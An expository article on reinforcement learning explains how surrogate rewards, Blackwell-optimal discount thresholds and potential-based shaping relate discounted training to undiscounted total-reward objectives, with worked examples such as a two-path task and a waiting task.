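# Surrogate reward functions that make a discounted agent optimal for an undiscounted total-reward task

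## The task, the discounted agent, and what a surrogate reward must preserve

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, such as points in a game or the distance a robot has just covered. People usually judge the trained agent by the plain sum of its rewards. But most training algorithms maximise a discounted sum, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. An agent can do very well on the discounted sum while doing badly on the plain one.

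One solution is to keep the discount and change the reward. The designer trains the agent on a surrogate reward, chosen so that the agent's best discounted behaviour is also best by the original sum. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) formulated the problem this way and proposed a method for learning such a reward from experience. The difficulty of the problem depends a good deal on what "also best" means, which takes a few definitions to make precise.

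### States, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r assigns a number to each step. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

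Suppose an agent follows some policy and receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The total is r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, and the discounted sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the numbers: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. A common rule of thumb puts the agent's effective horizon, roughly how far ahead it looks, at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and barely more than one for γ = 0.2.

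A total-reward task measures performance by the expected total reward, where the expectation accounts for any randomness in the transitions or the policy. A discounted agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, with γ below 1.

Three functions describe what is achievable in a total-reward task. The optimal value V*(s) is the best expected total from state s onwards. The action value Q*(s, a) is the best expected total after taking action a first. They depend on each other:

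Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + V*(next state) ], and V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a.

The advantage A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the change in value from taking a instead of the best action. It is zero for an action that attains the best value and negative for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the same three functions for a discounted agent, with the next state's value multiplied by γ. V*, Q* and A* are undiscounted unless a discount is mentioned.

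### The two-path task

Tessler and Mannor illustrate the conflict with a task of four states and two steps. The agent chooses left or right at the start and has no choices after that.

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Total | Discounted sum at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |

At the start, V* is 2 and going left has an advantage of −1. An agent with γ = 0.2 still goes left and gets only half the achievable total reward. The two choices have equal discounted value when 0.5(1 + γ) = 2γ, which gives γ = 1/3. Tessler and Mannor call this value the critical discount factor.

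A surrogate for this task is easy to find by hand. If the agent gets an extra reward of 1 for its first step to the right, the discounted sums become 0.6 for left and 1.4 for right. The agent now goes right and scores 2 on the original reward. The bonus is used only in training and isn't counted in that score.

The error need not shrink steadily as γ rises. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork where left pays 10 at once and right pays 0, then 50, then −50. The undiscounted totals are 10 and 0, so left is correct. Right has a discounted sum of 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent chooses correctly, but only because it mostly ignores rewards after the first step. A moderately far-sighted agent chooses right because it gives too little weight to the loss that follows the 50.

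### Why keep a low discount factor

Raising γ to 0.5 would fix the two-path agent without a surrogate reward. On larger problems, though, keeping γ lower shortens the planning horizon, which reduces the computation needed for planning and can also improve the resulting policy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent must estimate its model of the world from data, a policy found with a shortened horizon can outperform one found with the true horizon.

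Noise is a large part of the explanation. Many algorithms use temporal-difference learning, which moves a state's value estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that running a basic version of this algorithm with a lowered γ is equivalent, after rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, to running it with the intended, higher γ and a penalty on large value estimates. The penalty damps spurious estimates. In their experiments on small random grid worlds, where the intended γ was 0.99, a lower γ gave clearly more accurate value estimates when data were scarce. The benefit faded when the data covered the states unevenly.

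Each estimate is also computed from other estimates, so an error in one state spreads to the states before it. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that such errors build up over long horizons when agents learn from a fixed set of logged data, and that larger networks or lower learning rates do little to prevent this. Tessler and Mannor saw a similar limit on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with episodes of 1,000 steps. They scored the robot on the undiscounted total, but training worked best at γ of about 0.99 and became unstable above it. Samiei and colleagues got their best results with effective horizons of only 16 and 32 steps in a foraging task where the agent had up to 5,000 steps to gather 40 items.

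*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, however, that shortening the horizon can destroy information that no algorithm can recover. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, point out that recent work on training large language models by reinforcement learning uses no discounting (γ = 1), typically with a single reward at the end of each response. The case for a surrogate is strongest when the total depends on distant rewards and the learning algorithm cannot handle a γ high enough to reflect them.

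### When a total exists

With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the discounted sum always converges to a finite value, but the undiscounted total may not. An agent that earns 1 on every step forever has an infinite total, and one that earns +1 and −1 in turn has a running total that keeps switching between 1 and 0. People often use the average reward per step for tasks like these.

Total reward makes sense as an objective in three kinds of task. In the first, the episode has a known length T. In the second, the length varies but the episode is certain to end, as when the agent reaches a terminal state whatever it does. In the third, the episode may run forever but values are still finite. Lee and Ryu's condition for this third kind is that the sum of the positive rewards and the sum of the negative rewards each have finite expectation for every policy and starting state. Any state that a policy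 keeps returning to forever must therefore give zero reward on average under that policy, since otherwise the sums would grow without limit.

When the episode length is known, the best action may depend on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a two-state example. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. In an episode of ten steps, jumping at once yields 1 − 9 = −8, never jumping yields 0, and staying nine times then jumping on the last step yields 1. A policy based only on whether the agent is in A or B cannot carry out that last plan, because A looks the same at every step.

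Pardo and colleagues and Tessler and Mannor both solve this by adding the time left to the state. In effect, the task becomes T copies of itself, one for each step, and every action moves the agent to the next copy. When Pardo and colleagues gave the Hopper robot the time left, it learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, which gained distance and caused a fall that no longer mattered. The two-path task doesn't need the time left in its state, because the agent makes its only choice on the first step. A stationary reward depends on the state, the action and the next state but not on the time step, so whether a surrogate counts as stationary can depend on whether the state includes the time left.

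### The waiting task and two difficulties with undiscounted values

At each step of the second running example, the agent either waits and receives a reward of 0, or collects a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There is no time limit. Every policy has a finite total reward, so the task meets Lee and Ryu's condition, but it still shows both difficulties they describe for undiscounted tasks.

The undiscounted value of a policy can jump when the policy changes only slightly. Suppose an agent can collect a one-time reward of 1, and does so with probability ε at each step until it succeeds. For any ε above zero, it is certain to collect the reward eventually, so its expected total is exactly 1. At ε = 0, the total is 0. With discounting, the expected sum is ε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)), which falls continuously to zero as ε does. For γ = 0.9, it is about 0.09 at ε = 0.01 and about 0.01 at ε = 0.001.

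In the waiting task, the value jumps at the worst policy, where the jump does little harm. Lee and Ryu give a more harmful example, in which the value jumps at the optimal policy. The best action is to stay put for a total of 0, but if exploration gives the agent even a slight chance of leaving, it eventually leaves and gets −1. Lee and Ryu prove that the value is continuous as long as the policy gives every action a positive probability, which neural-network policies normally do by construction. If no reward is negative, the value is also continuous at the optimal policies.

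The other difficulty is that always choosing an action with the highest Q* need not give an optimal policy. Collecting has Q* = 1, and so does waiting, because the agent can still collect 1 on the next step. Waiting is worth 1 only if the agent eventually collects, but an agent that has learned Q* perfectly and always picks an action with the highest value may wait forever and end up with nothing. A surrogate reward of A* alone would not fix this, because both actions have an advantage of zero and the agent would be indifferent between them. Discounting breaks the tie, since at γ = 0.9 waiting is worth at most 0.9 and collecting is worth 1.

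### Four strengths of preservation

A surrogate reward r̃ links the discounted problem that the agent solves to the total-reward task on which people judge the agent. Each problem has its own set of optimal policies, and the two sets can correspond closely or loosely.

The loosest requirement is that at least one policy be optimal for both the undiscounted task and the discounted agent trained on the surrogate. A surrogate that gives zero reward everywhere meets this requirement in any task that has an optimal policy, because every policy is then optimal for the discounted agent. Whether the agent chooses a policy that is optimal for the task then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

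A surrogate is safe if every policy that is optimal for the discounted agent is also optimal for the undiscounted total. The bonus of 1 in the two-path task gives a safe surrogate. A safe surrogate may still exclude some policies that are optimal for the total. In the waiting task, with the original reward and any γ below 1, the discounted agent's only optimal policy is to collect at once, but waiting a hundred steps and then collecting gives the same total. The original reward is therefore safe here, although the two sets of optimal policies differ.

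Requiring the sets to be equal is stronger, and writers sometimes treat the two conditions as the same. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for instance, describes "invariance" in one sentence both as the condition that a policy optimal for the designed reward is optimal for the original and as leaving the set of optimal policies unaltered. Safety is enough for someone who only wants the task solved, but equality matters to someone who wants to choose among the optimal policies afterwards, perhaps for the one that is easiest to inspect. Some tasks, including the waiting task, have no stationary surrogate that achieves equality.

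An order-preserving surrogate meets the strongest requirement because it keeps the task's ranking of all policies. Suppose the two-path task had a third option, stopping at once for zero reward. The totals would be 2 for right, 1 for left and 0 for stopping. A surrogate that paid 3 for right, 2 for stopping and 1 for left, all on the first step, would have the correct optimal set but would wrongly rank stopping above left. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards with the same discount factor rank all policies alike, they share their optimal policies, and that the converse fails. Preserving order is harder for a surrogate because its ranking must match one computed with a different discount factor.

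The surrogate's ranking of suboptimal policies matters because real agents seldom reach the exact optimum. Safety guarantees nothing about an agent that falls slightly short of it, which could have a nearly perfect surrogate score and a very low total reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point with a grid world that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is defined only by its optimal policy, walking into the fire and standing still are both "not optimal", though hardly anyone would consider them equally bad.

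Abel and colleagues also treat an order over trajectories, meaning single runs through a task, as a different target from an order over policies. The difference is easy to miss because Tessler and Mannor state their aim in terms of trajectories. When chance plays a part, a surrogate can rank trajectories correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose three possible runs have totals of 0, 1.2 and 2, and a surrogate scores them 0, 1 and 10, which keeps them in order. A policy that yields the first or the last run on a coin flip has an expected total of 1, which is worse than the 1.2 from a policy that always yields the middle run. But its expected surrogate score is 5, which is better than the middle run's 1. The discounted agent would take the coin flip, so this surrogate is not even safe.

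## Keeping the original reward and raising the discount factor

Before changing the reward, a designer can try raising γ. Any value above 1/3 makes the two-path agent optimal for total reward, and every task with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold. But the threshold can be extremely close to 1, and the designer usually doesn't know where it is.

### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has at least one policy that is optimal for the discounted sum at every γ sufficiently close to 1. Such policies are called Blackwell-optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that counts how many times the ranking of two policies can switch as γ changes.

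A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state. Its discounted values solve a set of linear equations with γ in the coefficients, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values from a given starting state is also such a ratio. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many points, so the two policies can swap ranks only finitely often as γ rises from 0 towards 1. A finite task has finitely many deterministic policies and starting states, so there is some value of γ below 1 above which the ranking of these policies never changes.

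In the two-path task, the value of left minus the value of right is 0.5 − 1.5γ, so the agent's preference changes only at the critical discount factor of 1/3. The agent is indifferent at that point, so γ has to be higher than 1/3. In Samiei and colleagues' fork, the difference has two zeros, and only the larger one, at about 0.72, matters here.

If totals are finite, each policy's discounted sum approaches its total as γ approaches 1. A policy that is optimal for all γ near 1 therefore also maximizes the total. Above the threshold, any policy that is optimal for the discounted original reward is also optimal for the undiscounted task.

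Raising γ usually doesn't make the original reward an order-preserving surrogate, because the argument covers only deterministic policies. Suppose the two-path task also has the option of stopping at once for zero reward. A policy that goes right with probability 0.52 and otherwise stops has an expected total of 1.04, which is higher than the 1 from going left. At γ = 0.9, however, its discounted value is about 0.94, while left's is 0.95. Raising γ narrows the range of probabilities that reverse the ranking, but no γ below 1 eliminates it, since left receives part of its reward a step earlier.

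### Which threshold

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. They note that earlier writers often confused this with a lower number, the discount factor γ from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal.

Their example has three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately, the second gives 0, 6 and −8 on successive steps, and the third gives 0, 8/3 and −16/9. The first action is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards and is the only Blackwell-optimal one. But at γ = 3/4 the third action also has a discounted value of exactly 1, so an agent trained there might pick it and get an undiscounted total of only 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4 rather than 1/2.

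The Blackwell discount factor can also be higher than the total-reward task requires. Suppose that left gives rewards of 1, 0 and 2, while right gives 0, 3 and 0. Both total 3, so either choice is optimal for the task and the critical discount factor is 0. The discounted agent switches from left to right at γ = 1/2, so only right is Blackwell-optimal and the Blackwell discount factor is 1/2. An upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor is still always a sufficient γ for the total-reward task.

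### How close to 1 the threshold can be

Grand-Clément and Petrik also derived an upper bound that holds for any finite task with rational rewards and probabilities. It depends on the number of states n, on a common denominator m for all the probabilities and rewards, and on the largest reward r∞, measured in units of 1/m. The Blackwell discount factor is below

1 − 1 / (2 · N^(N/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^N), where N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r∞ · m^(2n) · 4^n.

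In the proof, the last discount factor at which two policies swap rank is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, and 1 is another root. A 1979 theorem by Rump gives a minimum distance between distinct roots that depends on the polynomial's degree N and the combined size L of its coefficients, so the last swap cannot be arbitrarily close to 1.

Some restriction on the rewards is unavoidable. If the right path gave a reward of 1.001 on its second step instead of 2, it would still have the higher total, but the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 0.998. As the difference between totals shrinks, the threshold for a task of the same size can get arbitrarily close to 1.

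Doubling the rewards in the two-path task makes them whole numbers without changing which policy is best. With n = 4, m = 1 and r∞ = 4, the formula gives a discount factor of about 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻³³, which rounds to 1 in standard double-precision arithmetic.

Later work has made the bound much tighter. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) uses sharper estimates of the coefficients and a root bound suited to this problem. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) roughly halves the degree of the polynomials by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because a policy that no single-state change can improve is already optimal. The paper also repairs one of the 2025 paper's results, which had relied on a number-theoretic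 theorem stated without a necessary condition.

The new bound is easiest to write with an interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. If W is the largest whole-number reward and M the common denominator of the probabilities, any ρ below

1 / (4 · W · M^(n − 1) · B)

is low enough, where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 items. In the two-path task B is 10, so ρ must be below 1/160.

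| Result for the two-path task | Value of γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| True threshold | 1/3 | 1.5 steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.9938 | 161 steps |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 0.99985 | 6,720 steps |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | about 2 × 10³² steps |

Even the best of these is far above the true value, as one would expect from a formula that has to cover the worst task of a given size. Some tasks do need a discount factor extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the agent can stay at the start for a reward of 0 or gamble for a reward of 1. With ten states and M = 10, each gamble has a one-in-ten chance of moving the agent one place along a chain. From each later place it advances again with probability one in ten and otherwise returns to the start. The last state is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every step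 forever. Reaching it takes nine advances in a row, which has a one-in-a-billion chance, so the agent declines to gamble only when the discounted penalty from the trap is around a billion, which requires γ within 10⁻⁹ of 1.

Gambling has a total of minus infinity there, so the task falls outside Lee and Ryu's finiteness condition. Tasks with finite totals can also require a discount factor close to 1, though less so if nothing is random. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the rewards are whole numbers from −W to W. Discounting removes at most a fraction t(1 − γ) of a reward t steps ahead, so a path's discounted sum stays within (1 − γ) · W · T(T − 1)/2 of its total. Two unequal totals differ by at least 1, so discounting can't reverse their order once 1 − γ is below 1/(W · T(T − 1)).

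For 1,000 steps and rewards of −1, 0 and 1, this guarantees that γ = 0.999999 is enough. Some tasks need a γ nearly that high. In one such task, the agent chooses between two paths. The first gives a reward of 1 for 500 steps and then −1 for 500 steps, for a total of 0. The second gives −1 for 499 steps, 0 for one step and then 1 for 500 steps, for a total of 1. The discounted agent takes the first path, which is worse, until γ reaches about 0.999998. The guarantee doesn't hold for tasks with randomness, because expected totals can differ by much less than 1.

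High values of γ make a good policy slower to compute or learn. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the known worst-case bounds for strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy when the task's rules are known, grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). For some methods that learn from samples without a model, the bounds grow with the cube of that quantity. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the first bound by about ten and the second by about a thousand. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that linear programming avoids the worst of this growth because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ, but it requires a known model, which an agent that must learn from experience doesn't have.

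### A cycle that seems to defeat every discount factor

*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents a task in which raising the discount factor γ appears never to help. The task has two ordinary states and an end state. In the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second state, and either action gives a reward of −1. In the second state, it can end the episode for a reward of −1 or return to the first state for a reward equal to γ.

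Starting from the first state, moving on and ending gives a total of −2 and a discounted sum of −1 − γ. Going round the cycle forever gives rewards of −1, γ, −1, γ and so on. The first lap has a discounted value of −1 + γ², and each later lap is worth γ² times the one before, so the whole infinite sequence comes to

(−1 + γ²) / (1 − γ²) = −1.

Since −1 is greater than −1 − γ, the discounted agent cycles for every γ between 0 and 1. Its undiscounted total falls without limit because each lap reduces it by 1 − γ. Yin and colleagues conclude that a discount factor arbitrarily close to 1 can still produce the worst possible behaviour.

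The calculation is right, but it doesn't describe one task. The reward for going back contains γ, so every change in γ creates a new task with a new reward. Blackwell's theorem is about a fixed task. If the reward for going back is a constant c, the cycle is worth (−1 + cγ)/(1 − γ²), and the agent prefers it to ending only while

γ² + γ < 1 + c, that is, while γ < (−1 + √(5 + 4c)) / 2.

With c fixed at 0.99, the threshold for γ is about 0.9967, so an agent with γ = 0.99 keeps cycling, while one with γ = 0.998 ends the episode as it should. With c = 0.999, the threshold is about 0.9997. For c near 1, the threshold is roughly two thirds of the way from c to 1, so if c is set equal to γ, γ is always below the threshold.

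The example shows that no single γ below 1 works for every reward function, even in a task with three states and four possible moves. A γ chosen before the rewards are known is therefore not guaranteed to work. For any one finite task with fixed rewards, Blackwell's theorem still guarantees that a high enough γ exists.

### A performance bound with a term that training cannot reduce

Yin and colleagues also bound how much total reward an agent can lose by training on the discounted objective. Their agent learns estimates of discounted action values and picks the action with the highest estimate. Training reduces the Bellman loss ℓ, the average squared mismatch between each estimate and the reward plus γ times the best next estimate. The agent's shortfall in total reward, averaged over starting states, is at most

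2K√(ξℓ) + 2K√(ξ(1 − γ)H) · ℓ^(1/4) + 2K√ξ · (1 − γ)H.

K is the length of the longest possible episode, and H is a limit on the size of the estimates. The factor ξ measures how poorly the training data cover the states and actions that a policy might visit, and it is 1 at best. Perfect training brings ℓ to zero, which eliminates the first two terms. The third term doesn't contain ℓ, so more training doesn't change it. It shrinks only if γ rises or the task has shorter episodes or smaller values.

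This is a good description of the risk, but an upper bound cannot show that the loss occurs. In the two-path task at γ = 0.9, K and H are both 2 and the third term is at least 0.8, yet a perfectly trained agent goes right and loses nothing. Yin and colleagues also take the bound as support for their claim about cycles, but K is infinite there, so the bound is infinite too and is compatible with any loss, including none. The third term does explain why a low training loss is not evidence that the agent is doing well on total reward. Yin and colleagues respond by changing the rewards instead of γ.

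### What happens in practice when γ rises

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the agent solves the discounted problem exactly. Tessler and Mannor's experiment with the Hopper robot shows what can happen when it doesn't. They trained the robot with TD3, an algorithm in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates their values. For each γ, they trained five times with different random seeds, then scored each run's best policy on undiscounted total reward over 100 further episodes.

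The average score peaked at roughly 3,200 with γ at about 0.99 and fell on both sides. Tessler and Mannor attribute the lower scores at smaller γ to short-sightedness and those at larger γ to noise in the learning process. If a short horizon were the only problem, the score should have kept rising or levelled off as γ approached 1.

Nobody knows the critical discount factor for Hopper, so the peak can't be read as an estimate of it. The best-performing γ could still be too low to maximize the total reward, and a learned surrogate did raise the average slightly at that same γ. Five runs per setting on one robot with one algorithm are also weak evidence for the peak's location, which Tessler and Mannor say depends on the environment and the algorithm. The shape of the curve is more informative, because it suggests that a designer who raises γ in search of Blackwell's threshold may run into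 unstable training first.

### Training with no discount at all

Language-model training seems to be evidence against this, since much of it uses γ = 1 and works. Lee and Ryu's results on policy gradient methods partly explain why. These methods adjust the action probabilities directly to increase the expected total reward. Because they don't simply pick the action with the highest estimated value, they avoid the problem of ties in Q* that can leave an agent waiting forever.

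The analysis assumes the finiteness condition described earlier, which a reward given once at the end of a response satisfies. It covers only policies that give every action a positive probability. The states the agent can return to forever are the same under all such policies, as are the states it must eventually leave for good. The agent's average reward in the first group is zero, so the total reward depends only on the second group, which the agent visits a finite number of times on average. The gradient is therefore well defined without a discount.

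Lee and Ryu prove convergence for two algorithms. Projected policy gradient takes a gradient step, then adjusts the policy so that every action has at least a small probability α. Its gap to the best policy that meets this minimum shrinks like 1/k after k updates. Natural policy gradient needs no minimum. It multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηQ), where η is the step size and Q is the action's value under the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Its gap also shrinks like 1/k if η is constant, and shrinks geometrically if η grows suitably.

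In the two-path task, right is worth 2 and left 1, so under the second rule with η = 1, each update multiplies the odds of going right by e, about 2.7. Five updates raise even odds to about 148 to 1, without a surrogate reward. If the same rule used discounted values with γ = 0.2, right would be worth 0.4 and left 0.6, so the updates would shift the odds towards left.

The limit is the best total that policies with all-positive probabilities can approach, which may be lower than V*. In Lee and Ryu's example of an agent that should stay put, an agent with any chance of leaving eventually loses 1 from its total, so the algorithms cannot approach the optimal total of 0. If no reward is negative, the two limits are equal. Even then, setting γ = 1 in the waiting task removes the incentive to collect sooner, because every policy that collects with positive probability has a total of exactly 1 and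 the gradient is therefore zero.

These theorems don't cover training a language model. They require finitely many states and actions, a separate parameter for each state-action pair, and a nonzero chance of starting in any state. The basic results also assume exact gradients. Lee and Ryu extend natural policy gradient to estimated values, but only with a simulator that can restart from any state and action. Their main experiments use two small grid worlds, and they leave neural networks to future work.

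Much of the contrast with Hopper probably comes from how each method estimates value. TD3 computes estimates from other estimates, so errors can accumulate over a long horizon, whereas Lee and Ryu's sampled version adds up the rewards along simulated runs. Tessler and Mannor mention evolution strategies and random search as other ways to optimise the total directly without the instability, but these must evaluate each new policy over complete episodes, so they generally need much more experience. A surrogate is most useful to a designer who depends on learned value estimates, perhaps because new experience is hard to collect, and who cannot raise γ far enough before those estimates become unreliable.

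## Potential-based shaping at a fixed discount factor

When a designer cannot raise γ far enough, the reward has to change, and a careless change can make the agent's behaviour worse. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states in which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With an extra reward of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip forward and back therefore gives 1, so an undiscounted agent does best by repeating it forever and never reaching the goal.

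One remedy is to take the 3 back whenever the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general theorem about rewards of this kind, which is the best-known guarantee about changing rewards. They showed that adding such rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal under the discounted objective, so any mistake that the discount causes remains.

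### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ be a function that gives each state a number, its potential. Potential-based shaping adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a step from state s to state s′. Ng and colleagues proved that an agent with discount factor γ has exactly the same optimal policies with this addition as without it.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along one run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

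[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so only the first and last terms remain. In an infinite run with γ < 1 and bounded Φ, the last term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.

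Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the optimal ones. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal. In each state s, shaping lowers every action's discounted value by Φ(s), so the differences between actions don't change.

### Why shaping cannot repair the two-path agent

In the two-path task, suppose that the agent and the shaping term both use γ = 0.2 and that the end state has a potential of zero. Write Φ(L) and Φ(R) for the potentials of the states after going left and right. The discounted sums are

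left: [0.5 + 0.2Φ(L) − Φ(start)] + 0.2[0.5 − Φ(L)] = 0.6 − Φ(start)

right: [0 + 0.2Φ(R) − Φ(start)] + 0.2[2 − Φ(R)] = 0.4 − Φ(start).

Φ(L) and Φ(R) cancel, so left stays ahead by 0.2 whatever potential the designer picks. This holds even if the designer knows the task perfectly and uses the true optimal totals as potentials, as the table does: 2 at the start, 0.5 after left and 2 after right.

| Path | First shaped reward | Second shaped reward | Discounted sum |
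|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 + 0.1 − 2 = −1.4 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | −1.4 |
| Right | 0 + 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 | 2 − 2 = 0 | −1.6 |

The designer has assigned the state on the right four times the value of the one on the left, yet the agent still goes left. The first shaped reward includes the next state's value, but multiplies it by 0.2.

The same holds in any task that meets the theorem's conditions. Shaping leaves the discounted agent's optimal policies unchanged, so a shaped reward is a safe surrogate only if the original reward was already safe. A surrogate that corrects the agent has to change the discounted ranking, which potential-based shaping never does. The bonus of 1 for the first step to the right works because it isn't a shaping term. If it were, adding nothing on the second step would force Φ(L) and Φ(R) to be zero, and shaping would then add the same amount to both first steps. The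 cancellation also requires the agent and the shaping term to use the same γ, and a later construction deliberately uses different values.

Wiewiora (2011) illustrates the limitation in another way, by comparing two agents that keep a table of action values and learn from the same experience. One receives shaping rewards and starts with every value at zero. The other receives only the original reward but starts with every value in state s at Φ(s). Both make the same updates, so their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). Shaping therefore only changes the initial guess, and a better guess can speed up learning without changing the answer it converges to. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that this equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the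 values.

Shaping with a good potential might still help indirectly, by making training workable at a γ high enough to give the right policy. If Φ equals the best achievable discounted value from each state, every state's optimal value in the shaped task is zero, and the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. The theorem doesn't guarantee this benefit, because it doesn't cover how fast an agent learns.

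### What the necessity claim covers

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if adding a fixed function F(s, a, s′) to the reward preserves the optimal policies for every set of transition probabilities and every original reward, then F must be potential-based. This result is often quoted as "only potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies", which is too broad because it leaves out these conditions.

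In rough outline, adding F preserves optimal policies in every task only if F has the same discounted sum along every run from a given state. If two runs from the same state had different sums, someone could build a task in which the agent chooses between them and the original rewards slightly favour the run with the smaller sum. Adding F would then flip the choice. Writing the shared sum from s as −Φ(s), we can split it into the first F plus γ times the sum from the next state s′. This gives −Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the shaping formula F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

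The original proof assumes that any state might lead to any other, which is unrealistic for a robot that can only move to nearby positions. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed that the conclusion still holds when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible. They require only that, whenever a state has two possible next states, different actions could lead to them. For example, if a designer knows that a task takes place on a grid but not where the walls are, they are still limited to potential-based shaping if the guarantee has to hold for every layout.

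A designer who knows the task fully has far more freedom. Adding 0.1 to left's first reward in the two-path task isn't potential-based, yet at γ = 0.2 left simply stays optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for known transition probabilities. A new reward r̃ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

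expected value of [ r̃ + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ is the optimal value function under the new reward.

They also use a version in which equality holds for any chosen set of actions, and the repair of the two-path task fits this version. With the bonus of 1, Ψ is 1.4 at the start, 0.5 after left and 2 after right. Going right gives 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4, which equals Ψ at the start, while going left gives only 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. So the necessity claim does not rule out a surrogate for a known task.

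Bahrpeyma points out that bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states usually aren't potential-based, but that other structure can make them harmless. For example, one method by Forbes and colleagues later subtracts each bonus before the episode ends, on a schedule that doesn't depend on future bonuses.

### Scaling and redistribution

Two other changes keep the optimal policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, scaling the rewards in the two-path task by 10 gives discounted sums of 6 for left and 4 for right. This scaling also enlarges the differences between action values, which matters for agents that choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on those differences.

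The second change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward among an action's possible next states while keeping the action's expected reward constant. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 either way. Changing the rewards to 3 for one state and −1 for the other keeps the average at 1, so the action's value under any policy doesn't change. Rewards for impossible transitions can change arbitrarily, because the agent never receives them.

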